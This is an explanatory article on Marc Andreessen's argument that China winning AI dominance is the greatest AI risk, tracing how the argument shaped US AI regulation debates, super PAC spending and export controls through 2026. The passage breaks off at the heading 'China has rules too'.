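# Marc Andreessen's claim that the greatest AI risk is China winning

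## What did Andreessen write about China?

The China argument is that the United States should not slow or restrict the development of artificial intelligence (AI), because China would then take the lead. One well-known source is *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published on 6 June 2023. Andreessen dismissed most of the harms people fear from AI and, near the end, said the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it. That October, he added in a statement to the US Senate that heavy regulation could give China the lead.

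As a student at the University of Illinois, Andreessen helped create Mosaic, an early graphical web browser, and he later co-founded the browser company Netscape. He then co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that buys stakes in startups in AI, cryptocurrency, biotechnology and other fields. On the day the essay came out, Guzman (2023) noted in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* that AI is core to many of the startups he invests in. He also sits on the board of Meta, which owns Facebook, according to a biography on the podcaster Sam Harris's website.

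OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot, in November 2022, and by the following spring AI was a political subject. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time). The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May. On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, released a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, and the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among them. Altman had also testified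 to a Senate subcommittee that month and urged Congress to regulate AI, according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*. Congress had not yet done so, and the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal.

Much of this alarm was about misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. Legislators usually respond with safety rules, which are laws meant to prevent severe harm from the most capable models, such as requirements for testing, incident reports and published safety plans. In the United States, both Congress and the states can pass such laws, and Congress can override state laws, which is called preemption. Andreessen wanted to stop the momentum towards regulation. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, published at the end of June, he said that a "hysterical freakout"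 had reached Washington and Brussels and that he could not let it continue.

### The essay before China comes in

Andreessen opened the essay by predicting that AI would give every child a patient tutor and every scientist a collaborator, speed up growth, raise wages, and reduce deaths in war by helping commanders make better decisions. He called developing and spreading AI a moral obligation.

He then divided the people who want restrictions into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", a scheme that economists apply to reform movements. During American Prohibition in the 1920s, devout Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction, while bootleggers grew rich by selling it illegally. In Andreessen's account, the Baptists of AI sincerely believe that the technology threatens humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if rules kept out startups and open-source competitors,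 and he also included people who are paid to warn about AI. He argued that the bootleggers usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". The same banks then grew much larger. This is regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Andreessen named no chief executive as a bootlegger, though Altman had recommended licences for powerful AI systems only weeks before.

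Andreessen then discussed five feared risks and rejected four of them. He called the idea that AI will kill everyone a category error, arguing that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that people build, own and control it. He complained that believers in this danger offer no testable hypothesis, and compared their movement to an apocalyptic cult. He treated worries about hate speech and misinformation as a pretext for censorship by "thought police". He used "AI alignment" for this second concern, though researchers normally use the term for the prevention of misalignment. He said the fear of job losses rests on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. When machines make goods cheaper, he argued, people spend what they save on other things, and that spending creates new jobs. He rejected the worry about inequality on the grounds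 that the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everybody.

The risk Andreessen accepted as real was that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will do more harm with AI's help. He argued that a ban would fail because the knowledge is already everywhere, and proposed two remedies instead. One is to enforce existing laws, which already forbid the bad uses he had heard of, and to pass new laws if other bad uses turn up. The other is to use AI for defence, for instance in cyberdefence, biological defence, or systems that let people prove a video is genuine.

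### The China passage

Andreessen discusses China only after this, in a little over 300 words of an essay of nearly 7,000. His premises, which he did not number, are as follows.

1. The Chinese Communist Party is developing AI, as the freer societies of the West are.
2. The Party sees AI as a tool of authoritarian population control, and it will export that tool through 5G networks, through the loans of its Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and through consumer apps such as TikTok.
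3. One side's AI will dominate the world.
4. Fear of AI holds the West back.
5. The other feared risks are unreal, or existing law and defensive AI can deal with them.

Andreessen concluded that the United States and the West should build AI and use it throughout their economies as fast as they can. He wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. He took his strategy from Ronald Reagan's approach to the Cold War: "We win, they lose."

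Andreessen turns this argument into a five-point policy plan. Big AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, but without regulatory capture. Startups should be free to do the same, without government help or competition from government-protected rivals. Open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. Governments and companies should work together to use AI to defend against misuse, disease, malnutrition and climate change. In the last point, the only one about China, he calls on the private sector, scientists and governments to work together to drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance", including inside China.

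Nobody disputes Andreessen's premise that China is developing AI. He also wrote that the Chinese Communist Party views AI as a mechanism of control, "full stop", and makes no secret of this. He quoted no Chinese document and supported the claim only with links, including one to a 2018 *New York Times* article on Chinese surveillance technology and one to a translation of the Chinese government's 2017 plan for AI. His argument requires only the weaker claim that control is one of the Party's aims for AI, along with the claim that Chinese systems would carry that control abroad.

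The premise about dominance is weaker, because Andreessen never defined AI dominance. He seems to have meant one side's AI prevailing worldwide technically, commercially and politically at once. But a country can have the best models and still lose customers abroad, and the harm he described spreads through network contracts, loans and popular apps. A government that needs a cheap 5G network may well buy the Chinese one even if American models are better. He offered little to address this beyond a general call for governments and companies to work together. He also didn't discuss the possibility that neither side prevails and two blocs each run their own systems.

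The fifth premise has a gap too. Andreessen lists hostile governments among the likely misusers of AI, so the danger from China is partly misuse of a kind he considered manageable. But American criminal law does not restrain the Chinese state within China. His argument then has to rely on defensive AI, and that may be one reason speed matters so much to his conclusion.

### From panic to regulation

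In the China passage of his essay, Andreessen wrote that the West should not let "ungrounded panics" about AI put it on the defensive. The passage doesn't mention laws, though readers often remember the essay as a warning that regulation would let China win. In July, Wladawsky-Berger (2023), who writes a blog on innovation, paraphrased the line as a warning about panics "that will limit its development and applications", which goes further than what Andreessen wrote.

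In his June essay, Andreessen did not himself make the familiar argument that panic leads to regulation, which slows American companies and lets Chinese companies overtake them. A reader can easily infer it, because he blamed moral panic for the demand for new AI laws and later put the China passage under a heading about the risk of not pursuing AI "with maximum force and speed". But he gave no reason to think that any particular rule would slow American companies by enough to matter.

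Andreessen came closer to calling China's victory the greatest AI risk the following month. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says A.I. could eliminate the need for labor* (Shin, 2023) reports his complaint on a podcast that Washington's logic was "to just attack U.S. tech companies" while the Chinese Communist Party prepared to supply other authoritarian rulers with AI.

In autumn 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was holding closed-door meetings called AI Insight Forums to prepare senators for legislation. Bloomberg Law's *Marc Andreessen and John Doerr Join Closed Senate Forum on AI* (2023) listed Andreessen among 21 panelists for the second meeting, on innovation. In his written statement, dated 24 October 2023, Andreessen wrote that "Overbearing regulations risk ceding our leadership to China". He had not said this explicitly in the essay.

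The essay carries a notice that its views are the individual's and not the firm's. The Senate text looks more like the firm's position, because six weeks later a16z partner Martin Casado (2023) repeated its national-security passage word for word in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, submitted to another of Schumer's forums.

That shared passage also describes how China could win. In this account, the United States leads in AI because American companies could do research without restraint. Calls for industry restraint and AI licences would produce rules that large incumbents could exploit. Those rules would push startups aside, and the country would lose their fresh ideas. China could then pull ahead in cybersecurity, intelligence and warfare, and set the norms that other countries' technology follows. Regulatory capture, which in June had been a complaint about competition at home, had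 by October become a reason why America might lose to China.

The description of China also changed. The essay describes a Party that wants AI only for population control, whereas the Senate passage describes a government that is building AI into its military strategy, surveillance and economic plans. The second description is easier to defend. It also makes China look more like an ordinary great-power rival, and the stakes shift from the survival of a way of life to "hard power" and "soft power".

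The sentence's meaning depends largely on what counts as "overbearing". Few people would defend an overbearing rule, so the sentence is hard to reject and does not settle much. The passage gives restraint and licensing as examples but doesn't estimate how much either would slow development. It also doesn't make clear whether requiring companies to publish a safety plan or report an incident would count.

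### Tensions in the text

Andreessen scorns the idea that AI will decide to kill people, but this is compatible with his fear of China. If AI is a tool with no will of its own, the danger comes from whoever controls it, and an authoritarian state is likely to misuse it.

His views on containment are harder to reconcile with his call for the West to keep China from dominance. He wrote that AI is "math and code", the easiest material in the world to come by and nothing like plutonium, and that only a totalitarian world government could stop its spread. He could answer that dominance is relative, and that the West can stay ahead even though China will have AI whatever anyone does, but this works only if a lead can last.

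Hardware is one thing that might make an American lead in AI last. AI models need compute, the processing power used to train and run them, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The United States uses export controls to restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Andreessen doesn't mention these controls in the essay. When Stratechery's Ben Thompson raised the subject a few weeks later, Andreessen compared chips to plutonium, as something a government can try to withhold. If controls could keep China "behind five years at a time", he said, "fair enough", though he expected China to find a way round them eventually.

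Open source raises the same problem more sharply. Andreessen's term covers what are now usually called open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, including Chinese companies and the Chinese army. Thompson asked him whether his support for open source conflicted with competition against China. Andreessen replied that Chinese espionage was so good that he assumed China got "nightly updates" of everything in American laboratories anyway. If so, publishing a model gives away little that China does not already have. But the reply damages his larger case, because a technical lead that a rival can copy overnight is hardly worth racing for. Western dominance would then have to rest on something else, such as better products, wider adoption or more chips, and the essay does not explain how faster laboratory work would secure those. In its summary of a 2026 conversation,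 *Marc Andreessen: Who Runs the World's AI?* (2026), a16z promises a discussion of why open source "complicates the US-China competition".

The writer Alan Jacobs, who posted an annotated copy of the essay, objected to the role Andreessen gave government. Jacobs asked who would build the defensive AI, given Andreessen's resistance to government interference. The five-point plan does answer this, since Andreessen opposed government regulation but welcomed government as a partner. It is less clear how startups can receive no government assistance while the government throws its "full power" behind American AI.

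Andreessen also held his opponents to a standard he did not apply to himself. He faulted people who fear extinction for having no testable hypothesis and no way to tell when danger is near, but he gave no measure of Chinese dominance, no date, and no way to tell whether China was winning. Researchers can check parts of his claim by studying Chinese surveillance systems and network contracts that already exist. Calling these the greatest risk from AI requires comparing them with other risks, which Andreessen had already set aside.

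## How has the argument been used in US policy?

American technology executives were making the China argument years before Andreessen's essay. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, begins in 2017, when the Chinese government published its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.) One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook used the same fear to argue against regulation, telling the Senate that if it restricted American innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

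Others cited China when they wanted the government to do more. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, pointed to Chinese progress and asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration announced broad export controls on advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

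Altman made a similar argument to the Senate in May 2023, a few weeks before Andreessen's essay. Senator Peter Welch, who wanted a new agency for AI, asked the witnesses what the perils of such an agency might be. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman named two. One was that "you slow down American industry" and China or somebody else makes faster progress, and the other was that the rules could burden smaller companies in a way that OpenAI could handle but they could not. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, added regulatory capture. Andreessen's Senate statement that October rested on the same two worries as Altman's, but Altman supported the agency. When Welch compared licences for AI with licences for nuclear reactors, Altman called it "a great analogy". Altman treated the danger from China as a reason to design the rules carefully,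 whereas Andreessen treated it as a reason to reject licensing.

Andreessen said in July 2023 that officials in Washington became more supportive of American AI companies when China came up. On Joe Rogan's podcast, he said he could have two conversations with the "exact same person" that "go very differently" (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*). In the first, the government hates the technology companies and wants to damage them. Once China comes up, the official says that American AI companies need to succeed and "we need to beat the Chinese". This is Andreessen's own account, and he named no officials. If it is accurate, the officials already believed that America had to beat China, and he only had to raise the subject.

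### The firm's campaign

In *The Little Tech Agenda* (July 2024), Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz wrote that "bad government policies are now the #1 threat" to technology startups. They called American technology supremacy "a first class political issue on par with any other" and said startups had always been at its forefront. They also promised to support or oppose politicians of either party based solely on how they treated startups. The agenda combined the argument about national strength with their firm's commercial interest in a single political programme.

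Andreessen Horowitz was already fighting SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. According to Transformer, the firm paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which carried the claim that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

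In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as far more expensive American ones. Andreessen called R1 America's "Sputnik moment". According to Semafor's *The US ‘must win’ the AI race with China* (2025), his business partner Anjney Midha said of the race in April, "We must win", and argued that American companies should pursue growth and not hold back over potentially harmful uses. Andreessen had spoken of a "new cold war" with China on Rogan's podcast, and he compared the contest with the Cold War again in June 2025.

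That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its founders said it would oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that without the right policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", along with economic strength and national security (Fortune, 2025). Andreessen had used nearly the same words in his Senate statement two years earlier.

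Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The group wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. By April 2026, it and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

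Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety rules for frontier models, and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary. Groups that favour safety rules, including one backed by the AI company Anthropic, spent $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and who told both sides that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

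Elsewhere, Leading the Future's record is weaker than its number of wins suggests. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 25 of the 28 candidates the super PAC had backed won their primaries. But it spent most of its general-election money on safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5 per cent of direct spending by the rival AI networks went to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

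### The Trump administration takes it up

President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on the day he took office in January 2025. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

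In May, Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress* quotes him asking whether the country would choose "entrepreneurial freedom" or "command and control". Altman had recommended licences two years earlier but now wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", according to Tech Policy Press.

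The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Supporters argued that fifty different sets of rules would hold American companies back in competition with China. Senators of both parties objected, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Three weeks later, the administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". The plan proposed removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, buying more AI for the government, and steering federal money away from states whose AI rules officials considered too burdensome. These were mostly instructions and recommendations to federal agencies, so the plan repealed no state law. Alongside deregulation, officials wanted the government to test frontier models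 for national-security risks and enforce export controls more strictly.

After another attempt at preemption failed in Congress, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. It too presented AI as a race with adversaries. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money, and called for a proposal for a national law. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and Congress had still not passed preemption by early December 2026. Preemption has probably become less likely, since Democrats will control both houses from January. In *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Parekh (2026) expects any federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed.

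### Policy changes course in 2026

In January 2026, Andreessen said on his firm's podcast that neither party in Washington wanted to get in the way of beating China, according to a translation by the financial site Longport (2026). Within six months, a Republican administration had taken the best models of one of the leading US AI companies off the market.

Early in June, Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 8 June Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, argued against going further. He warned that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that overregulation could erase that lead, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He especially objected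 to an "FDA for AI", meaning an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He had given much the same warning a year earlier, when he put China three to six months behind, so by his own estimates the American lead had grown. In August he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*.

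Four days after Sacks's June warning, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that put its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls. On ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about Chinese technology, Chris McGuire explained that giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology can count as an export under US law, even if that person is in the United States. The ban therefore covered foreign users in the country and abroad, and Coinlive reported that it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It said the government had cited national security but given no details of its concern, according to a Reuters report quoted in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026).

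The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations called this the first time the government had treated a frontier model, and not just the chips it runs on, as a controlled item. McGuire noted that the Biden administration had also written controls on models, but the Trump administration does not enforce them. The government later withdrew the controls on Anthropic, and both models were available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in the legal publication *Lawfare* called the result a licensing system in practice.

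Two months before the ban, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had praised Anthropic's Mythos as a step that would keep America ahead of China, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. After the ban, critics used the China argument against the administration. On 30 June, while the models were still offline, CNBC published *Trump administration’s AI crackdown opens door for China to close gap*. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, the conservative Heritage Foundation complained that the White House had "bypassed its own executive order" and pointed to strong new Chinese models.

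On 25 June, while the Anthropic ban was in force, Andreessen spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He was by then an official adviser to Trump, and the invitation, CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), introduced him as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to his firm's summary, also titled *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he warned that many of the biggest barriers to progress are "not technological but institutional", and blamed regulation, policy choices and a lack of infrastructure. The summary lists competition with China and export controls among the topics but does not give his view of the ban. That month he also posted an ironic piece that set two opposed views of AI regulation side by side, and Coinlive reported that he drew no single conclusion from them.

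### Did Andreessen change policy?

Andreessen had plenty of access to officials. He met with some in 2023, and the following year he made the national-security case for open-source AI to a Washington audience, in a conversation that Cowen (2024) published as *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event*. In 2025 he and Horowitz discussed regulation and China with Sacks, who was then in the White House, on a podcast that their firm reissued as *Replay 2025* (2026). Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, is a former partner at the firm. The firm's spending is also on the public record. All this makes it plausible that Andreessen influenced policy, but it doesn't show which decisions would have gone differently without him.

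Similar wording is weaker evidence. Andreessen wrote of "global dominance" in 2023 and the Action Plan has the same phrase in its first line, but many people had described AI as a race for supremacy by then. OpenAI, for example, mentioned China more than 30 times in its own recommendations for the plan, by Transformer's count. Andreessen can also pick up phrases from officials. Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and a February 2026 episode of the a16z podcast with Andreessen opens with the question "what is the world going to run on?"

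There is no evidence in this record that the essay changed a particular decision. It was more likely a popular statement of a view many officials already held, which Andreessen's firm then spent heavily to promote. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. The events of 2025 and 2026 suggest she overstated this, since the argument did not persuade the Senate to override state laws or stop the government from restricting Anthropic.

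### The conflict of interest

The AI startups that Andreessen Horowitz invests in stand to gain if the government leaves them alone. In his essay, Andreessen questioned the motives of executives who want rules and of people who are paid to warn about AI, so critics can fairly question his. The newsletter Nonzero did so in late 2025 in *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?*, an article about his dismissal of fears that AI will concentrate power. It cited Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it, but doubted that Andreessen was consciously dishonest.

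Whether Andreessen profits from the absence of safety rules has no bearing on whether those rules would give China the lead. His opponents have interests too. Anthropic could benefit from rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet, and it has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, the main super PAC network on their side, though on condition that the money is not used in elections. Transformer's main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. Hyams (2026) attacked the race with China in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* while sitting on the board of a super PAC that supports AI safeguards.

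But the largest AI companies have not acted as Andreessen's theory of regulatory capture would suggest. OpenAI favoured licences in 2023, but two years later its president was funding the campaign against state rules alongside Andreessen, and Meta had launched its own super PACs. Some of the richest companies in the industry evidently expect to do better with fewer rules.

Andreessen's interests matter most where his argument depends on his judgment. He has a financial reason to think safety rules would cost American companies a lot, and without an estimate of that cost, readers have to take his word for it.

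## Would safety rules give China the lead?

In June 2023, the month of Andreessen's essay, the magazine *Foreign Affairs* published a rebuttal of the China argument by Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and her co-authors. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* called warnings like the one Altman had just given the Senate overblown. Chinese researchers had told the writers that the country's language models were two or three years behind the best American ones. Those models also relied heavily on American research and chips. The article compared China to a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream, who would probably lose speed if the leaders did. It added that Chinese developers already worked under stricter rules than American ones.

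Toner's co-author Jeffrey Ding gave a slightly smaller gap in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview published that month. He said Chinese laboratories had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

### How large is the lead?

These estimates soon went out of date. A few months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models within the year. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* says that DeepSeek's technical advances were overstated, but that the shock exposed how many Americans had believed Chinese companies could only copy.

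China remained behind the United States that year, at least on an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Most estimates from 2026 put the US lead at six to nine months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind. In October Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, estimated the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimated six to nine months, the same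 range Sacks gave in June.

How far behind Chinese models appear depends partly on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have already seen. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so public benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

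The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. In Moonshot's own published results, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). British and American government testers found a much wider gap in hacking ability. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

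The American lead in compute is much larger. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one, and Wang puts it at about seven to one. China has trouble making advanced chips in large numbers. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

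### What would testing and disclosure cost?

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) tried to supply the estimate that Andreessen had left out. He looked at the safety rules then under discussion, chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These rules called for the largest developers to publish safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, report dangerous results to the government and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

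Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already did similar testing on budgets that Alexander put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same. He expected OpenAI's next major model to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1 per cent. People at AI laboratories told him that the main burdens would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1 per cent of training costs. Alexander added perhaps another 1 per cent for outside audits and technology to verify the location of chips, which he expected to be the next demands.

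He then applied this to a tenfold American lead in compute. If rules make training 2 per cent more expensive, the same money buys a training run about 2 per cent smaller, and the lead falls from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

Selling chips to China would do far more damage to the American lead than safety rules would. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose estimates Alexander used, calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, legally or otherwise. If the government let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a powerful chip, the ratio would fall below four. Alexander put it at about two. These ratios count one year's new chips, while his tenfold lead counts all the chips each country has, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. Alexander accused Sacks, among others, of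 attacking safety rules in the name of the race while working to loosen export controls.

He also thought safety rules might help the United States. SB 53 makes companies describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chip tracking would make smuggling harder. Modest rules might also prevent an accident that would lead a panicked government to impose much harsher ones.

The essayist Rohit Krishnan (not the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan) accepted most of these points but rejected the conclusion. He first objected, in Krishnan (2025), *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, that counting only the money spent on testing understates its effect, because engineers have to wait for evaluators and lawyers, and the whole organisation makes changes more slowly. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, but Krishnan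 argued that it slows the business by far more than that. He granted that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to justify the delay. He also wondered whether the brilliant young researchers that laboratories compete for would want to work under more compliance rules.

Krishnan's second objection was that rules accumulate. Financial regulation after 2008 and aviation security after the September 2001 attacks began with sensible precautions and kept growing. American states were already passing AI laws on discrimination, deepfakes, training data and chatbots, and each required a different kind of compliance.

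Krishnan also doubted that China would keep its current strategy. Alexander had described China as willing to stay a year or two behind America in models while putting AI into factories, drones and public services faster. Krishnan replied that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, believes in superintelligence, and that the Chinese government can redirect enormous sums when it sees an opportunity. He also did not expect better security to help America much, because laboratories already guard their models closely and Chinese progress did not seem to depend on theft.

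Krishnan thought most of the rules proposed at the time would not do serious harm, and he did not conclude that safety rules would make the US lose the race to China. He named five uncertainties, including how fast AI improves, how hard misalignment is to prevent and how much rules slow companies down. Giving each one four possible values produces 1,024 possible futures, and Alexander's argument holds in only some of them. Krishnan asked people to argue about particular rules.

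Alexander has the stronger argument on testing and disclosure rules. Even if his estimate is ten times too low and the rules add 20 per cent to training costs, the tenfold lead falls only to about 8.3 times. Costs would have to rise fivefold to reduce it to twofold. Krishnan's Facebook comparison gives a reason to expect hidden costs but does not measure them.

His other objections have held up better. Within a year of Alexander's essay, Amodei was calling for a waiting period between generations of models, a much heavier demand than audits and chip tracking. The evidence on Chinese strategy is mixed. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to spread AI through the economy and were not aiming for AGI (Chan 2026, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). *American Affairs*, however, describes a central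 government that has not settled on one approach and may be starting to take superintelligence seriously.

Most of the remaining disagreement depends on whether a delay of a few months would matter. If AI soon becomes good enough to speed up its own development, even a short delay could decide who gets the strongest systems first. If progress stays gradual, having more chips should matter more than a short delay.

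### What would a waiting period cost?

Alexander measured the burden of rules in compute, but a waiting period takes time, and the American lead in time is much smaller. Amodei's proposal would have a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it used a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the wait applied only to American companies, delayed them by exactly its own length, and left Chinese companies moving at their present speed, a 60-day wait would use about a fifth of a nine-month lead, and a 90-day wait would use half of a six-month lead. Two 90-day waits would use up the whole six months, unless American companies regained ground in between.

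This is an illustration, not a forecast, and each assumption could fail. American companies might lose less than a day for each day they waited, because they could keep doing other research. They also already lose time to accidents. Parrack writes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back weeks to months in 2026, and argues that a steadier pace might avoid some of these delays.

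Chinese companies might slow down too, as a 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs* suggested. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into what China produces from its own chips, talent and data, and what it gets from America through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one). The more China depends on American models, the less it would gain while American companies waited, but nobody has a good measure of how much it depends on them.

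A stricter proposal could delay American laboratories by more than their lead over China. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose shifting the laboratories' compute away from making models more capable and towards serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that capping compute for capabilities research at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. If Chinese companies lost no time, that delay would be longer than a lead of six to nine months.

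Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down anyway, because its main advantage is compute. As AI does more of the research, extra chips work increasingly like extra researchers. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. It could therefore use part of its compute for safety and still keep pace. The national compute ratio of nine to one overstates any single American company's advantage, and Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies could not. His argument also depends on export controls holding.

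The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also published a case for slowing down in September 2026. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* argues that the US can do both only if Washington gets serious about securing restraint from China in return.

### China has rules too

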